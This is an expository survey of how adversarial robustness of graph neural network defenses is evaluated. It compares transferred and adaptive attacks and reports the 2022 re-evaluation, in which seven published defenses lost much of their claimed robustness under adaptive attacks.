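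$$\mathrm{slack}_f(\tilde A)=\mathrm{acc}_f(\tilde A)-R_f\ \ge\ 0.$$

Ordinary test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new data. It can be too high or too low, and a larger test set makes it more precise. When accuracy under a transferred attack is used to estimate worst-case accuracy, however, any error is in the model's favor, as Uesato and colleagues point out. Reducing that error takes a better attack rather than more test nodes or training runs.

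Random changes are a poor way to look for a model's failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

Running several attacks and keeping the lowest accuracy tightens the bound, because each attack's accuracy is itself an upper bound on robustness. Carlini and colleagues advise doing this separately for each example, counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. The advice also applies to local attacks on graphs, where each target has its own budget, but not to global attacks. A global attack must use one perturbed graph for all nodes, and combining each node's worst outcome from several graphs would exceed the budget.

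(Lower bounds exist too. They come from certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget can change a given prediction, and the true value lies between the certificate and the best attack.)

The bound can be loose because the attacker searched badly. A greedy search may commit early to a poor edge, or the attacker may waste budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. More computing time or a better algorithm helps with that. A transfer attack has another flaw that no amount of computing will fix. Even if the attacker found the most harmful graph for the surrogate $g$, that graph would be only one member of $\Phi(A)$, and it might be harmless to the defended model $f$. Uesato and colleagues suggest checking whether an attack would converge on the worst case if it ran without limit, and they note that many transfer tests fail this check.

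### A graph made to hurt the baseline

If the slack were the same for every model, it would cancel out of comparisons, and comparisons are what most defense papers offer. They report an improvement over an undefended GCN:

$$G_{\text{reported}}=\mathrm{acc}_f(\tilde A_g)-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{GCN}}(\tilde A_g).$$

Here $\tilde A_g$ is the graph that the attacker optimized on the surrogate $g$. Both models get the same graph, which makes this look like a controlled experiment. But $g$ is a GCN without its ReLU. The baseline faces a perturbation that the attacker designed for something very close to it, and the defense faces one designed for something else. An even contest would give each model the graph that is worst for that model:

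$$G_{\text{fair}}=R_f-R_{\text{GCN}}=\min_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\mathrm{acc}_f(A')-\min_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\mathrm{acc}_{\text{GCN}}(A').$$

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the size of the error:

$$G_{\text{reported}}-G_{\text{fair}}=\mathrm{slack}_f(\tilde A_g)-\mathrm{slack}_{\text{GCN}}(\tilde A_g).$$

The reported gain is too high by the amount that the bound is looser for the defense than for the GCN. The bound is loose for the GCN too, since Metattack is greedy and works on an approximation. In principle it could be looser for the GCN than for the defense, and the reported gain would then be too low. But it will usually be tighter for the GCN, because the attacker optimizes on a near-copy of the GCN, while the defense is built to behave differently.

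Since $R_f$ is unknown in practice, researchers have to estimate the fair gain by attacking each model directly and using the strongest perturbation they find for each. The estimate is a difference between two upper bounds, so a weak attack on the defense can again overstate the gain. Tuning also affects the estimated gain. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defenses to be more robust to adaptive attacks, and did the same for the GCN, which had kept its default settings in the Pro-GNN comparison.

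People who design attacks expect them to weaken when transferred to defended models. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a "huge drop" in attack performance when perturbations are transferred from undefended to defended models, and introduces the result with "With no surprise". In a defense paper, the same drop would appear as a gain in robustness.

A recent table from Ngo and colleagues shows how large such a gain can look. They attacked a GCN and GNNGuard, a defense that removes or down-weights links between nodes with dissimilar features, and allowed one edge change per target. They kept each attack's surrogate the same whichever model they tested. On Citeseer, PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack designed for large graphs, made the GCN misclassify 34.5% of its targets after training and GNNGuard only 3.1%. They also tried a crude baseline attack that picks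 edges by node degree and features, without a surrogate. It was the weakest of the seven attacks against the GCN, at 15.2%, but was level with the best of them against GNNGuard, at 4.7%. The differences among the GNNGuard results are within the noise, so the crude attack is not really better there, but PR-BCD has lost the advantage it had over the crude attack on the GCN.

Ngo and colleagues were mainly comparing attacks, and they deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a particular defense. They did run PR-BCD directly on defended models, and they call the difference from the transferred version marginal. That could mean that the defenses are strong, or that the attack needed more adapting. Mujkanovic and colleagues, for example, had to rearrange GNNGuard's filtering step while attacking it, because the step suppressed the gradients for the edges it removed.

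### An invented example: the similarity filter

The numbers in this example are invented. A GCN classifies 84% of 1,000 test papers correctly. The defense is the same GCN with a filter that deletes links between papers with few words in common. The filter also removes some genuine links, which lowers clean accuracy to 83%. An attacker may add 100 links. Each added link between dissimilar papers causes an average of two more errors in an unfiltered GCN. Each added link between papers that share vocabulary but have different topics causes an average of 1.5 more errors, with or without the filter.

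An attacker working on the undefended GCN uses the whole budget on dissimilar node pairs because those do the most harm, but one who knows about the filter uses similar pairs instead.

| Graph | Undefended GCN | GCN with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 83% |
| 100 dissimilar links, chosen to hurt the GCN | 64% | 83% |
| 100 similar links, chosen to hurt the filtered model | 69% | 68% |

On the transferred graph, the filter deletes all 100 added links, so the measured loss is zero and the reported gain is 83 − 64 = 19 points. A fair comparison uses each model's worst result, which gives a gain of 68 − 64 = 4 points. The transferred attack therefore overstates the gain by 15 points.

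Comparing both models on the last row alone would be just as unfair in the other direction. It would put the filter one point behind the GCN, although the filter does some good by denying the attacker the most harmful links. Its value depends on how much weaker the next-best links are, and the transferred graph contains none of those. If each of them removed only 0.2 correct predictions on average, the filtered model's worst-case accuracy would be 81% and the fair gain 17 points. If each removed 1.9, the fair gain would be zero. In both cases, accuracy under the transferred attack would be 83% for the filtered model and 64% for the GCN.

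*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* proposes a filter based on this principle, which came from studying attacks on undefended models. In one example, Nettack targeted a Cora-ML paper with three links. It removed a link to a paper with a Jaccard similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. A filter easily catches such additions, but the attacked model had no filter, so avoiding them would not have helped the attack.

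An attacker who has a reason to evade the filter can easily stay above its threshold. If two papers with 20 listed words each share one word, their similarity is 1/39, or about 0.026, and the filter deletes the link at the threshold of 0.03 used in the DeepRobust example. If they share two, the similarity is 2/38, or about 0.053, and the link survives. Raising the threshold far enough to stop this would also delete genuine links, because real neighbors can be dissimilar too. The link that Nettack cut, which was one of the target's own, had a similarity of 0.113.

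Existing attacks are easy to adapt to this filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues restricted Nettack to links that the filter keeps. Their gradient-based attacks needed no change, because a link that the filter deletes has a gradient of zero, so the search skips it.

### When a transferred attack is informative

A transfer test is conclusive when the defense fails it. If accuracy collapses on a transferred graph, worst-case accuracy is at least that low, and it makes no difference which model the attacker used. If accuracy holds up, the defense has resisted that perturbation and will probably resist others that the same algorithm computes on the same surrogate. Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider such tests of very limited use by themselves. (Whether an attacker without knowledge of the defense is the more realistic opponent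 is a separate matter.)

Transfer tests can also expose a direct attack that isn't working. A direct attacker has more information and should do at least as well as a transferred attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example from image classification. The designers of thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, had attacked their own model directly and measured 80% accuracy. Images made to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, which showed that the direct attack was missing something. A better direct attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered it to 30%.

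For a transferred attack to stand in for an adaptive one, the surrogate has to respond to perturbations much as the defended model does. Suppose the accuracies of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every graph within the budget. Let $\tilde A_g$ be the worst graph for $g$ and $\tilde A_f$ the worst for $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_f(\tilde A_g)\le \mathrm{acc}_g(\tilde A_g)+\varepsilon\le \mathrm{acc}_g(\tilde A_f)+\varepsilon\le \mathrm{acc}_f(\tilde A_f)+2\varepsilon=R_f+2\varepsilon.$$

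The first and last inequalities use the similarity of the two models, and the middle one holds because $\tilde A_g$ is the worst graph for $g$, so the slack is at most $2\varepsilon$. A constant difference in accuracy between the models adds no slack. If $f$ were ten points more accurate than $g$ on every graph, the two would still have the same worst graph, and the transferred attack would find it. The attack transfers well if both models rank perturbations in the same order, at least among those that leave accuracy lowest.

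Closely related models can meet this condition. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) computed four perturbations of Cora on a GCN and applied them to a linearized version of it. The GCN's accuracies were 71%, 73%, 63% and 65%, and the linearized model's were 73%, 76%, 66% and 67%. A gap of two or three points is small enough for most purposes. Metattack transfers in the opposite direction, but the result supports the assumption that a GCN tested on a Metattack graph faces an attack nearly as strong as one computed on the GCN itself.

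An attacker can also use one defense as a surrogate for a related one. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports that perturbations computed on its own defense did more damage to robust models such as Soft-Median than to undefended ones. So the difficulty of a perturbation can depend on the kind of model it is tested on, whichever algorithm produced it.

An undefended GCN is a poor surrogate for a defense. The defense is designed to respond differently to the perturbations that hurt a GCN most, so $\varepsilon$ is large. In the invented example, the two models differ by 19 points on the transferred graph, and a guarantee of at most 38 points of slack is useless. Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing a surrogate as similar to the defended model as possible and training it on the same data.

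### The same mistake in image classification

Researchers working on images encountered these problems before anyone published an attack on a GNN. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting images that an attacker has altered. Carlini and Wagner attacked each method with knowledge of how it worked, and evaded all ten. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

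One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner tested trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put altered images into an extra class. It caught 98.5% of them when the attack was made against the unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected network itself, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger. They concluded that the properties people had thought were intrinsic to altered images were not. The traces of Metattack that Pro-GNN removes may not be intrinsic to attacked graphs either.

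The closest parallel to the graph protocol is the testing of a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. The denoiser had won a competition in which the attackers did not know what defense they faced. In what its designers called a "white-box" test, they attacked it with perturbations transferred from the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that test, the defended model kept 75% accuracy, but when they attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%.

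Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness even against attackers with full knowledge of the defense. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker, so standard attacks failed to find images that would fool the model, although such images existed. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two, both based on training with altered images, held up to the level their designers had claimed.

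Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defenses tested with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Accuracy under an attack described as adaptive can therefore still be a loose upper bound on robustness. The result doesn't estimate how often defenses fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. They also don't claim that the underlying techniques are worthless.

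In 2022 Mujkanovic and colleagues wrote that graph research had so far "completely ignored" this lesson. They don't explain the delay, but they note that graphs are harder to attack because the data are sparse and discrete and each node's representation depends on its neighbors.

These difficulties can explain only part of the delay, because some of the tools for adaptive attacks already existed. Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 that an attacker can handle a step with no usable gradient by running the defense normally and substituting a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients. Four years later, the *GARNET* paper still treated such a step as an obstacle. Convenience probably played a part too. An adaptive attack can't be published in advance for others to download, as a transferred attack can, because computing it requires the finished defense.

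## Seven defenses attacked directly: the 2022 re-evaluation

In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues built adaptive attacks against seven published defenses and compared them with attacks transferred from an undefended GCN. The defenses' robustness scores were 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks, and almost half of the defenses did worse than a well-tuned GCN with no defense.

### How the seven were chosen

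The researchers sorted 49 papers proposing robust GNNs, all from major conferences and journals, by how each defense works. They then picked one defense from most of the categories, favoring highly cited work with public code.

| Approach | Papers | Defense tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph before training | 7 | GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD |
| Learn a cleaner graph along with the classifier | 4 | Pro-GNN |
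| Train on adversarial perturbations | 10 | none |
| Other changes to training | 10 | GRAND |
| Reweight edges by a fixed rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Reweight edges with a probabilistic model | 6 | RGCN |
| Aggregate neighbors with a robust statistic | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | none |

(The paper calls the first two Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN.) The paper includes two defenses from the first category because both are popular and they work on unrelated principles. GRAND is the only one of the seven not built on a GCN. During training, it blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes, averages the remaining features across neighborhoods of several sizes, and penalizes differences between predictions made from different random versions of the features.

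The team fixed this selection before running any experiments and reported results for every defense in it, so they could not leave out one that proved hard to break. But they chose the seven for their popularity, and the results don't show how many of the other 42 would fail.

### Graphs, settings and attacks

The experiments use Citeseer and a graph that the paper calls Cora ML. According to the paper's appendix, that graph has the same numbers of nodes and edges as Cora in the released files, so it is not the larger Cora-ML of the original attack papers. "Cora" below means this graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues drew five random splits of each graph, in the same proportions as the released split.

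The researchers tested every defense in four settings: global and local attacks, each as poisoning and as evasion. Some of the defenses' original papers had tested fewer settings. For example, the GCN-Jaccard paper covers only evasion, and the GCN-SVD, GRAND and GNNGuard papers cover only poisoning. Global budgets went up to 15% of the edges, or 760 changes on Cora. For local attacks, the researchers drew 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, and allowed a number of changes up to twice the target's degree.

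The attacker knew the model, its learned parameters, the data and every defensive measure, and was limited only by the budget. Unlike Nettack and Metattack, these attacks did not have to preserve the degree distribution, partly because Zügner and Günnemann had already found that this rule hardly weakens an attack.

Since no algorithm is the strongest against every model, the team ran several in each setting. For global evasion they used two:

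- The fast gradient attack computes the gradient once and changes all the highest-ranked edges together.
- PGD gives each possible edge change a probability and adjusts the probabilities over many gradient steps, keeping the expected number of changes within the budget. It then draws 100 concrete graphs and keeps the most harmful one.

For global poisoning, the 2022 re-evaluation applied the same perturbations before training and also ran Metattack. It added a new attack, Meta-PGD, which combines PGD's steps with Metattack's method of computing gradients through training. Unlike Metattack, Meta-PGD can revise its earlier edge choices.

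For local attacks, the researchers used Nettack, the two gradient attacks and a brute-force search. The search tries every edge change next to the target or one of its neighbors, makes the most harmful one and repeats. It needs no gradients, and because it scores each change by running the defended model itself, it is adaptive without extra work. For local poisoning, the researchers only reused perturbations found in evasion and never took gradients through training, so those results may be further from the worst case than the others.

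### The transferred attack used for comparison

To measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense, the team also ran a non-adaptive attack. They computed it on a GCN with commonly used default settings, then tested each defense on the perturbed graph. For local attacks, they always used Nettack. For global attacks, they ran all their global methods on the GCN and, at each budget, transferred the perturbation that had degraded the GCN's performance most.

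Most defense papers transfer the output of a single algorithm, so Mujkanovic and colleagues expect their global comparison attack to be slightly stronger than the usual one. A stronger comparison attack makes it harder to find a large gap between transferred and adaptive attacks. Both attackers also had the same set of algorithms in the global setting, so the gap did not arise simply because the adaptive attacker had a better optimizer.

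### Scoring a defense over all budgets

A defense can look good at one budget and poor at another. The researchers therefore took the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks caused at each budget and joined these points into a curve. The curve never rises as the budget grows, because a perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. They also tested each defense on perturbations found on the others, though in most cases these made little difference.

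The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, but for global attacks someone has to decide where to stop. Accuracy goes on falling for as long as the attacker gets more edges, well past any reasonable budget. The team stopped at the point where the defender would do better to throw the graph away and use a network that sees only the node features. Their measure, the relative area under the curve (RAUC), is

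$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\frac{1}{Z}\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_0\big)\,db,\qquad c(b_0)=a_0,$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a_0$ the accuracy of the feature-only network, and $b_0$ the budget at which the curve falls to that level. The constant $Z$ scales the result so that the feature-only network scores 0 and a classifier that is always right scores 1.

In an example with invented numbers, the feature-only network is 65% accurate, which sets the floor. A GCN starts at 85% and falls in a straight line, reaching the floor at a budget of 10%. The area between its curve and the floor is a triangle of size 20 × 10 / 2 = 100. A perfect classifier would stay 35 points above the floor up to the largest budget of 15%, for an area of 525, so the GCN's RAUC is 100/525, or 0.19. A defense that starts at 82% and falls in a straight line to the floor at 12% has an area of 17 × 12 / 2 = 102, and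 its RAUC is also 0.19. The defense loses accuracy more slowly under attack, but its accuracy on the clean graph is three points lower, which cancels the benefit.

RAUC values are low even for good models. If the GCN in the example lost no accuracy under any attack, it would still score only 20/35, or 0.57, because it misclassifies 15% of the papers before any attack.

The local setting did not need this floor because the attacks broke virtually all targets within the maximum budget. The plain area under the curve (AUC) therefore measures how quickly the targets broke as the budget grew.

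### Adapting the attacks

An attack that works on a GCN can fail on a defended model for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The defense may contain a step with no usable gradient, or the attack may maximize the wrong quantity.

The second problem affects global attacks on any model. Many attacks maximize cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For a misclassified node this loss can grow without limit, so an attacker can increase the total by making wrong predictions more confidently wrong, which does nothing to accuracy. One of the replacements that Mujkanovic and colleagues used is

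$$\ell_{\text{attack}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y_i}z_{i,c}-z_{i,y_i}\Big).$$

Here $z_{i,c}$ is the model's score for node $i$ and class $c$ before the softmax, and $y_i$ is the correct class. The term in brackets is positive when the model misclassifies the node. Since the hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, the attacker gains almost nothing by pushing a misclassified node further from the decision boundary, and gains more by targeting nodes near it.

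The rest of the work depended on the defense. The team had a first working attack on GCN-Jaccard after about half an hour, because the attack only had to skip the edges that the filter deletes. For RGCN, they only had to increase one small constant to keep the attack numerically stable when it ran through training. GRAND's random blanking made the gradients noisy, so they used the same random seed in every step of the attacks that went through training. To give the attacker gradients for edges that did not exist yet in Soft-Median-GDC, they computed the distance from each node's median to all nodes instead of only its neighbors.

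The attack on GCN-SVD took three days. The defense's low-rank approximation removes much of what Nettack adds before it reaches the classifier, which wastes much of Nettack's budget. Gradient attacks fail because the gradient of the approximation is so unstable that a small change to the graph can alter it completely.

The team got around this by estimating in advance how much of each new edge would survive. Row $i$ of the adjacency matrix can be read as a point in a space with one dimension per node. The low-rank approximation projects all these points onto the few directions that matter most, which are the leading eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_r$ of the matrix, with $r=50$ in these experiments. A new edge between $i$ and $j$ moves point $i$ one step along dimension $j$, and point $j$ one step along dimension $i$. The surviving part of a step along dimension $j$ is the diagonal entry $P_{jj}$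 of the projection matrix, which gives each edge a weight:

$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^\top,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}).$$

Write $\delta A$ for the attacker's changes, $L_r$ for the low-rank approximation and $\circ$ for multiplication cell by cell. The attack then replaces the troublesome step with

$$L_r(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;L_r(A)+\delta A\circ W.$$

The first term on the right is constant, and the second has a simple gradient. An edge with weight 0.8 counts almost fully in the search, and one with weight 0.02 hardly counts at all. The leading eigenvectors have few large entries, so only a few nodes have high weights, and the attacker concentrates on those. The same weights work in Nettack, which adds $\log W_{ij}$ to its score for an edge, and in the brute-force search, which skips every edge weighted below 0.2.

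The method assumes that the eigenvectors keep roughly the same direction as the attacker changes the graph, and the researchers found that they do in practice. If the assumption failed, the attack would only be weaker, because the attacker uses the approximation only to find a perturbation. The reported accuracy comes from running the complete, unmodified GCN-SVD on the resulting graph.

Pro-GNN has several parts that work together, and no single insight was enough to break it. The first attempt used PGD to find a perturbation against an already trained model (evasion), then applied that perturbation to the graph before training. This worked only if the defender trained with the attacker's random seed, and therefore the same starting weights, because the perturbation exploited quirks of one trained model. The team then trained several copies with different seeds and attacked a randomly chosen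 copy at each PGD step, which favored perturbations that harm all of them.

The nuclear norm, the term that pushes down the rank of Pro-GNN's learned graph, also makes training very slow and has no usable gradient. The attackers left it out when they trained their copies and when they took gradients through training, then put it back for the final test. PGD sometimes got stuck and needed random restarts. Meta-PGD also stalled early, so they started it from a strong perturbation that it had already found on a GCN. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the attack succeeded only when they combined all of these tricks.

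A designer who saw an ordinary PGD attack fail against Pro-GNN could easily have concluded that the defense was robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that people who propose a defense should make a reasonable effort to break it themselves, and that much of this work can be reused for other defenses.

### Tuning both sides

When the team first attacked the defenses, many did poorly with the settings their designers had published. The researchers then looked for settings that made each defense more robust to the adaptive attacks without lowering its clean accuracy, and did the same for the undefended GCN.

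The GCN's hidden layer grew from 16 units to 64, and its dropout rate, the share of values that training randomly sets to zero, rose from 0.5 to 0.9. With these changes, it became substantially more robust without any defensive mechanism. GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD also improved with the same changes. If a paper tuned only the defense and left the GCN at its defaults, its results table would show a gain in robustness that did not come from filtering edges or reducing rank.

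Ngo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers in this field often test their own models under more favorable conditions than they do the baselines.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defenses on a single random split and could not search all possible settings, so someone might still find a configuration of one of these defenses that holds up better. They found nothing substantially better than the defaults for GNNGuard, or for Soft-Median-GDC on Cora. In its final settings, GCN-Jaccard deleted only links between papers with no words in common, a looser filter than the threshold of 0.03 in the DeepRobust example.

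### What the defenses kept

Across the defenses, graphs and settings, the area scores averaged 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. In 85% of the cases, the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided t-test.

The table shows RAUC on Cora under global attacks. The "transferred" columns use the strongest perturbations computed on the tuned GCN. The study's official non-adaptive attack is similar but used an untuned GCN. The "adaptive" columns use perturbations computed on the model in each row.

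| Model | Poisoning, transferred | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, transferred | Evasion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | – | 0.12 | – | 0.21 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
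| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Under the transferred attacks, all seven defenses beat the GCN in both settings, so a paper on any one of them could have reported an improvement. Under adaptive evasion attacks, only Soft-Median-GDC is clearly ahead of the GCN. GRAND and RGCN lead by 0.02 or less, Pro-GNN is level, and the other three are behind. GNNGuard drops more than any defense except GCN-SVD. It scores 0.39 under the transferred evasion attack, almost as good as Soft-Median-GDC, but only 0.15 under the adaptive one, well below the GCN.

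In poisoning, every model except GCN-SVD falls between 0.10 and 0.13. The order within that range means little, because the GCN's figure drops from 0.12 to 0.10 if the attacker uses a perturbation computed on Pro-GNN, which would put it level with three of the defenses that seem to be behind it.

GCN-SVD accounts for part of the average drop, but not most of it. The seven scores in this table fall by an average of about 44% in poisoning and 43% in evasion. Without GCN-SVD, the averages are still about 36% and 35%.

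The results also depended on the graph. GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora, and the researchers found Cora harder to defend in the local setting. Models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, and the researchers saw no sign of a trade-off between the two. Part of this correlation comes from how RAUC is defined, because a curve that starts higher encloses more area.

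*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, which proposes a newer defense, reports accuracies for six of the seven defenses on a dataset it also calls Cora ML. It follows the 2022 study's split sizes and tuning, and attacks each model directly with PGD. The figures are percentages of correct predictions after evasion attacks.

| Model | Clean | Global, 5% | Global, 10% | Global, 20% | Local, 50% | Local, 100% |
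|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-only network | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Undefended GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 12.0 | 2.7 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 83.7 | 73.9 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 |
| RGCN | 85.7 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 59.8 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 85.6 | 76.5 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 21.3 | 4.0 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 30.7 | 14.0 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 76.2 | 70.7 | 61.6 | 18.7 | 7.3 |
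| Soft-Median | 85.0 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 46.7 |

(The clean column is for the whole test set. The feature-only network scores higher in the local columns because those cover only the target nodes.)

The two studies broadly agree. At a global budget of 10%, five of the six defenses are within 1.5 points of the GCN, and the sixth, Soft-Median, is 5.9 points ahead. Its advantage is much larger for local attacks. With changes equal to half the target's degree, it classifies 62.7% of the targets correctly, against 12.0% for the GCN, though a network that doesn't use the links gets 72.6%. So Soft-Median does improve robustness, but at that budget a defender who cared only about the targeted nodes would be better off without the graph.

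### The collapse of GCN-SVD

Poisoning 2.5% of Cora's edges, or about 127 links, reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to 24%. An evasion attack with a 5% budget reduced it to 9%. Cora has seven topics, so guessing at random would get about 14% right.

On the released Cora graph with 5% of the edges changed, GCN-SVD had scored 78.4%. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* also found that it matched the paper's own defense against Nettack, but notes that GCN-SVD was designed specifically to counter that attack. The LowBlow results in *GARNET* suggested that GCN-SVD might be vulnerable, though that attack changed 20% of the edges.

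GCN-SVD relies on attacks changing mostly the smaller singular values of the adjacency matrix, as Nettack does. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the singular values before and after their own attacks, and found that attacks on GCN-SVD changed the larger values more and the smaller values less than attacks on a GCN did.

They also found that effective attacks on an ordinary GCN can disturb the strong singular values. Changes to the weak singular values, which GCN-SVD removes and Pro-GNN's nuclear norm penalizes, are therefore not a reliable sign of an attack, even on an undefended model.

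None of this explains why GCN-SVD ends up so far below the GCN, since a filter that attackers can evade should at worst be useless. The low-rank step seems to make the model more fragile. The strongest attacks connected nodes with very high degrees. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that GCN-SVD is especially sensitive to these changes because high-degree nodes dominate the leading eigenvectors.

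### How far the results reach

The 40% figure compares two attacks by the same team on the same tuned models. Readers cannot use it to correct published scores on the released Metattack and Nettack graphs, because Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run the defenses on those graphs. The gap there could well be larger, since the team's global transferred attack was probably stronger than Metattack alone. The figure also refers to areas, not percentage points of accuracy. The paper understates its result when it describes earlier estimates as 40% too optimistic, because if the adaptive score is 40% lower, the transferred score was about two-thirds too high.

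The adaptive results are still upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the bound is probably tighter for the GCN than for the defenses, because many researchers have spent years refining attacks on GCNs, while each defense faced one team's first attempt. A better attack would therefore probably lower the defenses' accuracy more than the GCN's.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the 2022 study, introduced a better attack that doesn't use gradients. The attack starts with a collection of random perturbations and measures the model's accuracy under each. It then combines pieces of the most harmful ones, makes some random changes and repeats the process. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack, the gradient-based PR-BCD. In a local test on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed to flip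 16 nodes within ten edge changes, while the new attack failed on two.

The defenses still differed under the evolutionary attack. A budget of about 5% was enough to push the accuracy of many models below that of a feature-only network, but the attack needed at least 20% to do the same to Soft-Median. Soft-Median's lead has now held under several different kinds of attack, which is better evidence than any single test.

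Akhondzadeh and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier research that applies to the 2022 evasion results. In the usual citation-graph setup, the model has access to the entire clean graph during training, including the test nodes. A model could memorize that graph, ignore the attacker's later changes and appear perfectly robust. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid this by training on part of the graph and adding the test nodes later. The 2022 poisoning results don't have this problem because the model never has access to the clean graph.

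Both graphs in the 2022 study have fewer than 2,500 nodes, mainly because most of the defenses can't handle larger graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues also built a version of GCN-Jaccard for numerical features and ran it on a citation graph of about 169,000 papers. This version showed some robustness to a transferred attack but did slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive one. The small graphs showed the same pattern, but this larger result comes from one defense and one random seed.

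The study's biggest gap is adversarial training, in which the model learns from graphs that an attacker keeps perturbing. Ten of the 49 papers fall into this category, and the study tested none of them. Mujkanovic and colleagues give three reasons. First, adversarial training needs a clean graph to start from, and under poisoning the defender doesn't have one, so the training might even reinforce the attack. Second, an adaptive poisoning attack would have to take gradients through a training run that itself contains many attacks, which requires an extreme amount of computation. Third, it was unclear in 2022 whether adversarial training helped against edge changes, because the reported gains seemed to come from other techniques used with it, such as training the model on its own predictions.

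## How well perturbations transfer between models

The 40% gap in the 2022 re-evaluation applies to one surrogate, the undefended GCN, but an attacker could choose a different one. So Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested each of eight models (the seven defenses and the GCN) on the perturbations they had made for the other seven. The share of the damage that carried over ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the pairing.

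### Testing each model on the others' perturbations

For each model, the researchers took the most harmful perturbation they had found at each budget. They ran the other models on these perturbations and computed each one's RAUC, the area score on which 0 means no better than ignoring the graph. A lower score means a more damaging attack. This gave an eight-by-eight matrix for global poisoning on Cora and another for global evasion. The diagonal of each matrix holds the adaptive attacks, which were optimized against the same model they were tested on.

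The adaptive attack did the most damage in 15 of the 16 cases, although two of the 15 are ties at two decimal places. The table compares it with the most damaging perturbation transferred from any other model, which is named in brackets.

| Model tested | Poisoning, adaptive | Poisoning, best borrowed | Evasion, adaptive | Evasion, best borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 0.12 | 0.10 (Pro-GNN) | 0.21 | 0.26 (GCN-Jaccard, RGCN) |
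| GCN-Jaccard | 0.10 | 0.14 (Pro-GNN) | 0.18 | 0.31 (GCN) |
| GCN-SVD | 0.02 | 0.14 (Pro-GNN) | 0.02 | 0.25 (GNNGuard, GRAND) |
| RGCN | 0.11 | 0.12 (Pro-GNN) | 0.22 | 0.28 (GCN) |
| Pro-GNN | 0.10 | 0.11 (Soft-Median-GDC) | 0.21 | 0.27 (GCN) |
| GNNGuard | 0.10 | 0.15 (Pro-GNN) | 0.15 | 0.36 (GCN-Jaccard) |
| GRAND | 0.13 | 0.13 (RGCN, Pro-GNN) | 0.23 | 0.33 (RGCN) |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.12 | 0.12 (Pro-GNN) | 0.29 | 0.40 (GCN) |

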